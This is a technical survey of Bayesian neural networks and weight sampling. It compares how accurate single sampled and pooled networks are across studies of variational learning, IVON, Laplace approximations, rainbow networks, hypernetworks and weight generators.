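In the later lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro interprets the plots from this test and from Two Moons, an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes. The uncertainty of ensembles and Flipout fell with more data, but Flipout's was much higher than the ensemble's on the smallest sets. On the sine curve, the uncertainty from dropout hardly changed with the number of points, as expected with a fixed dropout probability. It fell on Two Moons, but the measure there was the entropy of the pooled prediction, which also includes each member's own uncertainty.

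Valdenegro-Toro also trained image classifiers on 1 to 5,000 images per class from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pooled accuracies were similar for all methods at every size, though ensembles were usually slightly ahead and dropout was competitive below ten images per class. Nearly all methods were well calibrated on the training images but poorly calibrated on test images when data were scarce. Calibration on test images and detection of out-of-distribution images both improved with more data.

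These classifiers are a weak test of sampling whole networks. Valdenegro-Toro used Flipout only in the output layer and turned off its prior so that training would work at every training-set size. Without a prior, nothing in variational learning keeps the weights uncertain, so Flipout's accuracy here doesn't show how accurate networks sampled from a posterior would be.

### Single members in the wind-power study

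There is very little evidence on single sampled networks. Valdenegro-Toro reports pooled accuracy, and Rosso and colleagues and Fisher and Marzouk measured how widely predictions vary, but none of them gives the accuracy of one sampled network at different training-set sizes. Chen and Yu don't report it either, but it can be calculated from their figures.

Chen and Yu first compared Bayes by Backprop, random masking (which sets each weight to zero with a probability of 1%) and deep ensembles of five networks on artificial data. The data came from the curve x sin x, with noise that grows with x. The networks had about 1,200 weights, and there were five data sets at each training set size. Because Chen and Yu knew the true curve, they could measure the squared error of each method's average prediction without the noise. Adding the spread to this error gives the mean squared error of the individual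 members, by the identity used earlier.

| Training points | Variational, average prediction | Variational, single member | Masking, average prediction | Masking, single member | Ensemble, average prediction | Ensemble, single member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.88 | 9.32 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
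| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 training points, a network sampled from the variational distribution was about as accurate as a separately trained one. A masked network had twice the error, although the masked networks' average prediction was as good as the ensemble's. The spread among masked networks hardly changed between 500 and 1,000 points.

With 100 training points, nearly all the variational networks missed the last peak of the curve. Their predictions had the smallest spread of the three methods, but the squared error of their average prediction was 20 times that spread. The estimated noise variance included much of this shared error and was 11.1, compared with a true average of 3.1. A small spread on a small training set can therefore mean that all the networks underfit in the same way.

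The methods also used different training losses, which affects the comparison. In a separate test with 500 points, Chen and Yu varied how much weight examples with high predicted noise received when the network fit the average outcome. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, a single member's error was 0.43 for the variational method and 2.67 for the ensemble. When errors of the same size counted equally regardless of predicted noise, it was 0.17 and 0.20. In this test, the choice of loss mattered more than whether the networks were sampled or trained separately.

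More data within a range also did little to improve predictions outside it. All 1,000 training points had x between 0 and 10. For x between 10 and 15, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 30% to 35%, whichever method produced them.

Chen and Yu then predicted the output of a working wind turbine, using 3,951 to 39,511 ten-minute records and networks of about 13,000 weights. The same calculation gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single member, which here includes the noise, as a percentage of 3,600 kilowatts.

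| Method | 3,951 records | 39,511 records |
|---|---|---|
| Variational | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Masking | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Sampled networks again caught up with separately trained ones under the variational method but not under masking. The spread of the variational networks fell by a factor of about 65. However, training used the same number of passes through the data at every size, so the larger sets also meant about ten times as many training steps. When Chen and Yu trained on only the smallest set for up to four times as many passes, the spread still fell by a factor of 47. One overall score of the forecasts improved, but the coverage of the 90% intervals dropped from 95.2% to 85.5% and the log loss rose from −2.17 to 13.4. A fall in spread is therefore poor evidence that the networks have learned from additional data, unless the comparison also controls for the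 length of training.

### Power laws for spread

Rosso and colleagues measured how spread changes with the number of training examples N and fitted power laws of the form N^γ. In theory γ is −1, so quadrupling the data would reduce spread to a quarter. If γ were −0.5, the same increase would reduce it only to a half.

Their cleanest test of the theory used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small network for Two Moons, with training sets from 100 to 1 million points. Spread followed a power law over the whole range, and a fit to sets of up to a few thousand points predicted the spread at a million. In another Two Moons test, a linearised Laplace approximation approached the 1/N rule regardless of the prior's strength. Both tests used the same small network as the data grew, so they avoided the problem that Fisher and Marzouk describe.

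For larger image classifiers, Rosso and colleagues used dropout, deep ensembles, and Markov chain sampling of only the first one or two layers. Spread mostly fell with more data, including on corrupted images. The CIFAR experiments used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images. Four points over a fourfold range are too few to distinguish a power law from many other smooth curves. Rosso and colleagues acknowledge that the exponents vary unpredictably with the network's design and training, and that no theory yet predicts them.

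In one case, combining dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights in flat regions of the loss, made spread on CIFAR-10 increase rather than decrease with more data. A possible explanation is that flatter regions contain a greater variety of functions. Extrapolating spread to a larger data set therefore requires keeping the training method fixed.

They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model, with low-rank adapters and applied a Laplace approximation to the adapters' weights. Spread stayed flat however many fine-tuning examples they used, which they attribute to the huge amount of text in the model's original training. A prior that dominates the fine-tuning data would also produce a flat curve, as in the example with a curvature of 0.000001, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

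These experiments show how quickly ensemble members come to agree, but not whether they become accurate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make a related objection, that the power laws describe only the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement among members.

### Language models trained on more text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how more data affected their small character-level language models, which had up to 170 million weights. They let the learning rate decay fully at each data budget, because an intermediate checkpoint from one long run would mix the effect of more text with the effect of an unfinished learning-rate schedule.

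Spread changed little beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a model with 50 million weights. Under the 1/N rule, it would fall by a factor of eight between 25 and 200 bytes per weight. The models kept learning over this range, and for those with 6 million to 50 million weights, the pooled prediction's loss above the estimated minimum fell by about a sixth. A member's average loss is the pooled loss plus the spread, so the individual members also improved, without becoming much more alike.

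The ensemble members were trained separately rather than sampled from a weight distribution. The 1/N rule describes how a distribution narrows around one solution, but separate training runs can end at different solutions, and more text does not necessarily bring those solutions closer together. Networks sampled around a single solution might still become more alike with more text, but this experiment didn't include any.

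## Which architectures tolerate sampling?

Width can help a network tolerate random weights. Each neuron receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and independent errors in many small contributions partly cancel. If neurons have independent errors of the same size, the error in the average of 100 neurons is a tenth of a single neuron's, and in the average of 10,000 it is a hundredth. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, relied on this averaging to draw networks in which every hidden neuron is new. They estimated a weight distribution from one trained image classifier and measured the accuracy of networks drawn from it, without pooling the networks' predictions.

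### Rainbow networks

Each row of a layer's weight matrix W contains the incoming weights of one neuron. Guth and colleagues treat the d rows as d samples from one Gaussian with mean zero, and estimate its covariance as

C = WᵀW / d.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and four neurons, with weights (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variances in C are then 4.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the weights of a new neuron have standard deviations of about 2.1 and 0.7. The covariance preserves how strongly the layer uses each input, or each combination of inputs, but not the weights of individual neurons.

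Drawing every layer independently would fail because each weight in the second layer applies to a particular neuron in the first. If the new first layer had the old neurons in a different order, the second layer's weights would apply to the wrong ones. The layers therefore have to be drawn in order.

1. Draw new neurons for the first layer from its Gaussian.
2. Run the training images through the new layer and through the trained one, and find the rotation A that best maps the new outputs onto the trained ones.
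3. Rotate the second layer's covariance to match, C′ = AᵀCA, and draw the second layer from N(0, C′).
4. Continue to the last hidden layer, then rotate the trained output weights in the same way.

Each draw therefore takes several passes through the training images as well as random numbers.

The test used scattering networks with seven hidden layers, which are convolutional networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets. Training only determines how each layer combines its channels (the separate feature maps it receives). At the largest width, the trained network was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 and a sampled network was 85% accurate. Retraining only the last layer of the sampled network raised its accuracy to 89%. Most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, although Guth and colleagues mention one that reached 90%.

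The hidden weights of these networks come from a Gaussian centred on zero, so a draw is typically about 1.4 times as far from the trained network in weight space as a network with all its weights at zero would be. The failed Laplace samples of earlier sections were often much closer. A sampled network can therefore be far from the trained one and still work, provided that each layer still fits the one before it.

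The gap between the sampled and trained networks shrank as the networks became wider. Guth and colleagues also proved that the outputs of rainbow networks converge to one fixed function as all the layers widen. The guaranteed rate is slow. Even in the best case, halving the bound on the mean squared error requires layers 16 times as wide. For networks like theirs, the theorem guarantees hardly any improvement, so the evidence for the effect of width is mainly experimental.

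The same theorem shows why the spread of rainbow networks' predictions is not a sound measure of uncertainty. In the limit, all the sampled networks make the same predictions, even if the training set was tiny. An accuracy of 85% suggests that the covariances contain most of what the network learned, but the experiment doesn't test whether the sampled networks disagree where the training data don't determine the answer.

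The result also depends on the architecture and the task. On ImageNet, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths used in practice. Ordinary convolutional networks learn spatial filters that respond to particular orientations and frequencies, and a single Gaussian can't reproduce that set of filters. Using predefined filters instead of learning them avoids this problem.

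Part of the learned covariance seems to be common to many image tasks. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) compared the weights of VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers. In every layer after the first, the main spatial patterns were nearly the same for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and even for a network trained on random labels. After alignment, the covariances across channels were also similar between data sets over a range of layers, though less closely. Someone with few images might therefore reuse the covariance from a network trained on a larger set, but similar covariances don't guarantee accurate sampled networks. The similarity is another reason not to interpret the width of a learned weight distribution as uncertainty about one particular data set.

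### Width and depth under other methods

With a diagonal Gaussian, widening the network can make the sampled networks useless. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared variational learning, using a diagonal Gaussian, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 500 noisy measurements of the curve x² sin(10x). The networks had a single hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units, with either ReLU or sigmoid activations. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units, variational learning reverted to the prior instead of fitting the data, so the sampled networks were practically untrained. This didn't happen with ReLU or with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

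Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that wide networks with a diagonal Gaussian behave this way if the activation function is an odd function, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z), plus a constant. A rough calculation shows why. Let the output be Σ v_i φ(u_i x) over d hidden units, with a prior variance of 1/d for each v_i and 1 for each u_i. The best variational distribution can diverge from the prior by at most B nats, where B doesn't grow with width, because otherwise the prior itself would give a better value of the objective.

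Moving the mean of one v_i by m uses dm²/2 nats, so a total of B nats lets each of the d output weights move by √(2B)/d. A ReLU unit has a positive average output under the prior, so these small moves add up to a change proportional to √(2B), whatever the width. An odd unit has an average output of zero, so its input weight must move too, by at most about √(2B/d). The total change is then proportional to 2B/√d, so going from 20 to 2,000 units makes the largest possible change ten times smaller. The sigmoid's constant of ½ doesn't help, because it shifts the prediction equally at every x.

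Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave more accurate pooled predictions than variational learning at every width, although it underestimated the uncertainty about the curve. But when Sheinkman and Wade increased the depth from one to six layers of 20 units, the variational ReLU networks became more accurate and their intervals covered the truth more often. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got worse with ReLU, where its running time grew more than 15-fold, and no better with the sigmoid, where it grew more than 30-fold. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains explored the larger weight spaces poorly, in which case the sampler caused the decline, not the posterior. All these results are for pooled predictions on a one-dimensional curve, so they provide little evidence about large classifiers.

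### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each signal and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. Training computes both numbers with weights that differ from those of a sampled network. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs of typical size 1 and its signal has a stored variance of 1. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4 to the variance, so the signal leaves the normalisation with a variance of 1.4. If 20 such layers in a row each pass on the excess, the final variance is 1.4²⁰, or about 840, and the signal is 29 times too large.

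Recomputing the stored batch-normalization statistics for each sampled network brings the variance back to 1 in every layer, which is why Maddox and colleagues did so for SWAG. The correction doesn't remove the noise, which still makes up 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the variance in a single layer of this example.

Dropout causes a similar mismatch. A unit with a constant output of 1, dropped half the time and doubled otherwise, outputs either 0 or 2, so its variance rises from 0 to 1. Batch normalisation stores a variance averaged over many masks, which doesn't fit a network with one fixed mask. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Model Patching*, blamed the hard zeros for the damage that dropout often does to batch-normalised networks. They replaced the zeros with several trained versions of a small part of the weights, such as the normalisation layers and the first and last layers. Each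 draw picks one version per layer, so two versions in each of 20 layers would give about a million networks.

This increased the number of weights in a ResNet-18 from 11.7 million to 13.8 million. On ImageNet, Chang and colleagues reported better accuracy and calibration than with dropout or ordinary training, but the members of their ensemble share most of their weights, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of noise in the whole network.

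Batch normalisation still conflicted with weight noise five years later. For their largest image classifier, Shen and colleagues avoided this by using filter response normalisation, which has no stored numbers that could fail to match the sampled weights. But in the Markov chain experiments that Izmailov and colleagues reran, batch normalisation gave the higher pooled accuracy in every comparison.

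### The same network under different distributions

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, applied several methods to the same architecture, a ResNet-18, on two image data sets. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The ensemble in the first row contains ten separately trained networks. The methods in the other rows each use one weight distribution or chain.

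| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 79.5% | 70.3% |
| Laplace approximation | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| Dropout | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Markov chain with small batches | 73.7% | 58.3% |
| SWAG | 70.9% | 66.4% |
| Diagonal Gaussian, variational | 57.9% | |

With a ResNet-18, the Laplace approximation was the best of the single distributions on CIFAR-100 and by far the worst on TinyImageNet. Fitting a Laplace approximation around each of ten networks and pooling them raised the TinyImageNet accuracy only to 37.0%. How well a ResNet-18 tolerates sampling therefore depends on the dataset.

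The Laplace members' disagreement was also misleading, because most of it had little to do with whether an image was familiar. Their mutual information on ordinary TinyImageNet test images was five times the deep ensemble's. On out-of-distribution pictures of textures, it rose only 14%, while the deep ensemble's more than doubled.

Laurent and colleagues also measured how far each distribution was from the weights of 1,000 separately trained networks, an admittedly debatable stand-in for the posterior. On TinyImageNet, the Laplace approximation was the closest of the single distributions despite its low accuracy. But after they removed differences that came only from rescaled weights or reordered neurons, the Laplace approximation was the farthest away, and the four methods ranked the same by closeness as by accuracy. This match is based on only four methods, and it didn't hold for a network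 of 392 weights on MNIST, where the most accurate single-distribution method was also the farthest away.

### Large networks trained with weight noise

Shen and colleagues used IVON to learn a diagonal Gaussian for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and its pooled accuracy was 75.1%. The 57.9% for variational learning came from the same architecture, data set and form of distribution, so it doesn't show that a ResNet-18 is unsuited to a diagonal Gaussian. The training recipes differed in other ways too, but the gap of 17 percentage points shows how much accuracy depends on the learning method.

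IVON computes its training loss on randomly drawn weights, so training directly rewards sampled networks that fit the data. Its results therefore show how well a network can learn to tolerate sampling, and an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture might do worse. Shen and colleagues compared the network at the centre of the distribution with a pool of 64 sampled networks for four architectures. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results.

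| Architecture | Weights | Calibration error, centre | Log loss, centre | Log loss, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 272,000 | 0.069 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 million | 0.119 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| PreResNet-110 | 4 million | 0.136 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 0.152 | 1.28 | 0.91 |

Pooling reduced the log loss by 5% for the smallest network and by 29% for the largest. The reduction also grew with the number of weights on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, probably because the larger networks were more overconfident at the centre, so pooling had more to correct. On TinyImageNet, the centre of the smallest network was already well calibrated, and pooling raised its calibration error from 0.020 to 0.060. Accuracy changed little, with gains of at most one percentage point on any of the three data sets. Pooled predictions were still accurate for the 110-layer network and for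 the ResNet-18, which has wide layers.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights was 77.30% accurate at the centre of the learned weight distribution and 77.46% accurate when 64 samples were pooled. Ordinary training reached 76.63% with SGD and 75.16% with AdamW. As with the smaller networks, the centre alone gave most of the gain over ordinary training, and pooling mainly reduced calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.022.

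Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models from scratch. For the largest, with 773 million weights, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the difference is about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging the predictions of sampled models improved on the centre only with more than eight samples. Adding samples to the average can't raise its expected loss, so a single sampled model must have been no better than the centre on average, and was probably worse. The centre is therefore the sensible choice when compute allows only a few passes per prediction.

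Pooling clearly lowered accuracy in one network, a small recurrent one that reads text word by word. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 89.6% at the centre of the weight distribution to 87.7% with 64 samples, and the log loss rose from 0.43 to 0.57. On news topics, pooling didn't hurt the same architecture. This may be because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every word, so an error in them can build up over a long review. If a signal grows by 1% too much at each of 200 steps, it ends up more than seven times too large. However, the gates in such networks limit this growth, and Shen and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

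### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, fine-tuned three transformers that process images and text together: ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3. The tasks were VQAv2, which involves answering questions about photographs by choosing from 3,129 answers, and NLVR2, a visual reasoning task with two possible answers. The accuracy of IVON's pool of 64 samples was within half a percentage point of the centre's on both tasks, sometimes above and sometimes below. On VQAv2, the pool's calibration error was 0.018 or 0.019 for all three models, compared with 0.035 to 0.071 at the centre.

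Dropout with 64 masks was about as accurate and well calibrated as IVON on VQAv2, so these transformers tolerated both methods. The methods differed when a model could decline to answer. Wieczorek and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation across samples from the pooled probability and accepted only answers with a high enough result. For IVON with the smaller BEiT-3 on NLVR2, this raised the share of questions the model could answer from 10.6% to 15.4% at an error rate of 0.5%. The subtraction did not consistently help with dropout. The spread of IVON's samples therefore contained some information about errors that the pooled probability did not.

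The 2026 Markov chain results of Sommer, Diao and colleagues for a vision transformer also give accuracy only for the pooled members, so they don't show how accurate single members are.

The table below gives results for different architectures. The point estimate is the centre of the distribution or, for rainbow networks, Markov chains and dropout, an ordinarily trained network. A blank cell means the comparison doesn't include that figure. Only two rows give the accuracy of a single sampled network, and in both it is well below the point estimate's. With IVON, the pool is within about one percentage point of the point estimate except in the recurrent network.

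| Architecture and task | Method | Point estimate | One sample | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering network, CIFAR-10 | Rainbow covariances (Guth and colleagues) | 92% | 85% | |
| Small network, MNIST with strong noise | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (Izmailov and colleagues) | almost 60% | about 20% | |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (Izmailov and colleagues) | 83.4% | | 89.6% |
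| Small classifier, CIFAR-10 | Laplace, Kronecker factors (Immer and colleagues) | 80.9% | | 21.7% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Laplace (Laurent and colleagues) | | | 33.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | IVON (Shen and colleagues) | 62.4% | | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | IVON (Shen and colleagues) | 72.7% | | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | IVON (Shen and colleagues) | 77.3% | | 77.5% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | IVON (Shen and colleagues) | 89.6% | | 87.7% |
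| ViLT, VQAv2 | IVON (Wieczorek and colleagues) | 69.6% | | 69.7% |
| BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | IVON (Wieczorek and colleagues) | 79.0% | | 78.9% |
| BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | Dropout (Wieczorek and colleagues) | 78.6% | | 78.4% |
| BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 | IVON (Wieczorek and colleagues) | 88.8% | | 89.3% |
| Llama 2 with an adapter, six reasoning tasks | IVON (Cong and colleagues) | 78.9% | | 77.8% |

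## Can a second network learn to generate accurate and varied members?

Many draws from a Gaussian around a point estimate are inaccurate because the good weight settings don't fill the Gaussian's simple shape. A second network can represent far more complicated distributions. It takes a vector of random numbers z and returns a complete set of weights, w = h(z), so every new z gives a new member. Rainbow networks also have entirely new hidden neurons, but those are drawn from Gaussians estimated from one trained network. Researchers train the second network either directly on the task or on a collection of existing trained networks.

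### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Ha and colleagues proposed hypernetworks in 2016, and a year later Krueger and colleagues proposed Bayesian hypernetworks, which take random noise z as input. Each training step draws a new z, generates the weights, runs some training examples through the resulting network and backpropagates the loss into the hypernetwork. Training changes only the hypernetwork's own weights. There can be very many of these, because the last layer needs an output for every generated weight. If that layer has 100 inputs, it needs a billion weights of its own to generate 10 million.

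Training a hypernetwork only to minimize the average loss of the networks it generates does not encourage varied members, because that loss is lowest if the hypernetwork ignores z and always returns the single best set of weights. The divergence term of variational learning would prevent this, but it requires the probability density of the generated weights, which is hard to compute for an arbitrary hypernetwork.

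Safta, Wonnacot and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification of neural network models of evolving processes via Langevin sampling*, get around the problem by generating the weights in many small steps,

w ← w + f(w)Δτ + √(2Δτ) ε,

where f is a learned network, Δτ is the step size and ε is fresh normal noise. The prior follows the same kind of path, with a fixed pull towards its centre in place of f. Both paths contain the same amount of noise, so the divergence depends only on how far the two pulls differ along the way, which is easy to compute.

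### HyperDM

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, used a hypernetwork without such a term. Their method, HyperDM, turns eight random numbers into the weights of a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise from a random picture step by step. They drew ten sets of weights and generated 100 images with each. They estimated epistemic uncertainty as the variance between the ten average images, and aleatoric uncertainty as the average variance among images from the same weights.

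They tested HyperDM on reconstructing CT scans from sparse measurements and on forecasting temperature maps six hours ahead. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the pooled prediction. Each 10-decibel increase in PSNR means the squared error is one tenth as large.

| Method | Training time, CT scans | PSNR, CT scans | PSNR, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 47 minutes | 30.3 dB | 31.3 dB |
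| Ten separately trained networks | 441 minutes | 35.0 dB | 32.8 dB |
| HyperDM | 49 minutes | 35.2 dB | 33.2 dB |

HyperDM matched the deep ensemble in about a ninth of the training time, but these figures don't show how accurate a single generated network is. The evidence for its estimates of epistemic uncertainty on these tasks comes from two altered images: a scan with added metal implants and a map with an added hot spot. The estimates highlighted both additions, and they showed the hot spot more clearly than the deep ensemble's did.

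Chan and colleagues argue that the generated weights don't collapse, because many different weight settings give plausible predictions. That explains how varied members can all have a low loss, but the loss doesn't reward variety. The loss is a squared error, and the members' mean squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so training pushes that variance towards zero on the training data. Any remaining disagreement may depend on the random initialization and when training stops.

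A smaller experiment is consistent with this. Chan and colleagues trained HyperDM on noisy points from a sine curve and compared it with a Bayesian network trained by Bayes by Backprop. The squared errors below are converted from the reported PSNR on the assumption that it uses a peak value of 1. (A peak of 2 would make them four times as large.)

| Training examples | HyperDM, pooled error | HyperDM, spread | Bayesian network, pooled error | Bayesian network, spread |
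|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.142 | 0.00019 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.000022 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 0.009 | 0.000012 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 800 | 0.009 | 0.0000018 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The noise in the data had a variance of 0.01, so HyperDM had little left to learn once it had 400 examples. With 100 examples it was less accurate than the Bayesian network, and its error was about 700 times its spread. This comparison is rough because the spread may be for a single input and the error for the whole test set, but that difference probably doesn't explain a factor of 700. HyperDM's spread fell as the data grew, which Chan and colleagues present as evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty. It fell by a factor of about 100 when the data grew eightfold, much faster than the 1/N rule predicts.

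### GenUQ

A different loss can reward disagreement directly. Yen, Jones and Patel (2025), in *GenUQ*, trained a hypernetwork with the energy score,

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the observed outcome, and X and X′ are the predictions of two independently generated networks. (The paper prints the signs the other way round and puts the half on the other term, evidently by mistake.) Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If every member predicts 0.5, the score is 0.5. If half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is better. Squared error would favour the members that all predict 0.5.

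The disagreement this loss rewards is aleatoric. In the example, the best members would still be split between 0 and 1 after a million more observations. Yen and colleagues designed GenUQ for randomness in physical systems and acknowledge that it has limited capacity for epistemic uncertainty.

GenUQ generates only a small random subset of the weights and learns the rest in the usual way. In a test network of 16,131 weights, it worked when up to 1.6% of them were random. At 6.4%, training failed in three of four configurations, and at 25.6% it always failed. Yen and colleagues suspect that when too many weights are random, so many different settings fit equally well that training can't settle on a distribution.

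GenUQ was also used to predict where a porous steel sample breaks under tension, and this test includes results for single members. A single member found the right location in 63.3% of cases, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary network, but its predicted damage had a lower relative error (42% against 49%). The reported accuracy rises to 93.4% with 256 members, but that figure counts the best of the 256 predictions, which a user can't identify without knowing the answer.

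### Learning from a collection of trained networks

The other approach is to train the generator on a collection of weight vectors from trained networks, much as an image generator is trained on photographs. The generator is never trained on the original task. Flow matching is a common method for this.

1. Draw a vector of noise w₀ and a trained network w₁ from the collection.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1 and form the mixture w_t = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁.
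3. Train the generator to predict the velocity w₁ − w₀ from w_t and t.
4. To generate a new network, start from fresh noise at t = 0 and follow the predicted velocity in small steps to t = 1.

If a weight has noise −1 and trained value 3, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0 and the generator should predict a velocity of 4. Many pairs of noise and trained values give similar mixtures, so the generator learns their average velocity. Diffusion models over weights are similar, but learn to remove noise in steps.

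The order of the neurons makes the averaging difficult. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves it to a different point in weight space. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each has about 7 × 10^70 such versions. If one version has neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 and another has them in the opposite order, averaging the two gives weights of 0 and 0, and neurons with those weights compute nothing useful.

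One remedy is to align the collection first. Ainsworth and colleagues' Git Re-Basin method reorders each network's neurons to match a reference network as closely as possible. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, Erdogan (2025) aligned networks this way and also removed the arbitrary scaling of ReLU neurons by giving each neuron's incoming weights the same length. On easy tasks, single generated networks matched trained ones. On harder tasks they were worse, but their pooled predictions were comparable to a trained network's. A later comparison lists MNIST accuracies of 78.6% for a single generated network and 93.3% for the originals.

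### New networks or near copies?

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a generator has learned a distribution, since a copy of a trained network is as accurate as the original. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether four generators were copying trained networks.

- Hyper-Representations compresses image classifiers with an autoencoder and samples from the compressed versions.
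- G.pt is a diffusion model trained on millions of checkpoints (saved weight settings) from tens of thousands of training runs.
- HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each represent a three-dimensional shape, here aeroplanes.
- P-diff is a diffusion model trained on 300 consecutive checkpoints from a single run. In the test, it generated two batch-normalisation layers of a ResNet-18.

Zeng and colleagues measured the distance in weight space from each generated network to the nearest training network, and compared it with the distance from a training network to its own nearest neighbour. They also measured how often the two networks in each pair predicted the same class. For G.pt they allowed for reordered neurons, and for Hyper-Representations they compared the generated networks with the autoencoder's reconstructions of the training networks.

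| Generator | Distance, training to nearest training | Distance, generated to nearest training | Agreement, training pairs | Agreement, generated and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | 75.6% | 98.5% |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | | |
| P-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The evidence of copying is strongest for Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion. For G.pt, the agreement figures are weak evidence either way, because networks that are all about 94% accurate agree on most images anyway.

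Zeng and colleagues then compared the generators with a method that needs no learning, adding Gaussian noise to the training networks. They measured novelty by error overlap, the number of test images that both networks get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two networks each make 100 errors and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. They chose the amount of noise so that the noisy copies overlapped with the training networks about as much as the generated networks did. At this matched level of novelty, the noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations.

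P-diff did better than added noise, and its networks were more accurate than its training checkpoints. But two other simple methods gave very similar results. One averages 16 checkpoints, and the other fits a separate Gaussian to each weight across the checkpoints and samples from it, which is nearly the same as diagonal SWAG. P-diff's networks looked new only because its training checkpoints were almost identical. For comparison, ResNet-18s trained from different starting weights were about 44 away from their nearest neighbour.

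Shorter training, larger or smaller generators, dropout, added noise and training on reordered versions of each network did not substantially reduce the copying without harming accuracy. HyperDiffusion stopped producing recognisable shapes when Zeng and colleagues added just one reordered version of each network to its training data. An image diffusion model trained on 2,749 flower photographs, the same number of examples as HyperDiffusion had, did produce new images, so the number of examples isn't the only problem.

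A generator that copies its training networks, exactly or with noise, is useless for estimating uncertainty because the user could do as well without it. Suppose it has learned from ten networks and returns an exact copy of one of them at random. A thousand draws then contain about a hundred copies of each network, so their pooled prediction and spread are practically the same as those of the original ten. Noisy copies disagree more but are less accurate.

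### The case for generating weights

Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, argue that the field should treat trained weights as a standard type of data to generate, like images or text. They point out that good solutions have a lot of structure a generator could learn. Low-loss paths often connect separately trained networks, the loss is flat in most directions, and much of the apparent variety among solutions comes from reordered neurons. Kai Wang, one of the authors, also led the work on P-diff.

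They accept the findings of Zeng and colleagues and propose requiring every generator to beat copying, interpolation and averaging. They also propose measuring how much the generated networks disagree and how much pooling them helps. Their evidence of progress mostly concerns speed and scale. One system generates complete image classifiers with up to 200 million weights, and another generates adapters for an 80-billion-weight model. This progress doesn't show that generated networks disagree where knowledge is lacking, because an adapter that suits a user's request is valuable even if it resembles a training example.

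Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, trained flow models on collections of 100 separately trained networks and recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics for each generated network. On CIFAR-10, individual generated ResNet-18s were 93.6% accurate with alignment and 93.5% without it, compared with 94.5% for the originals.

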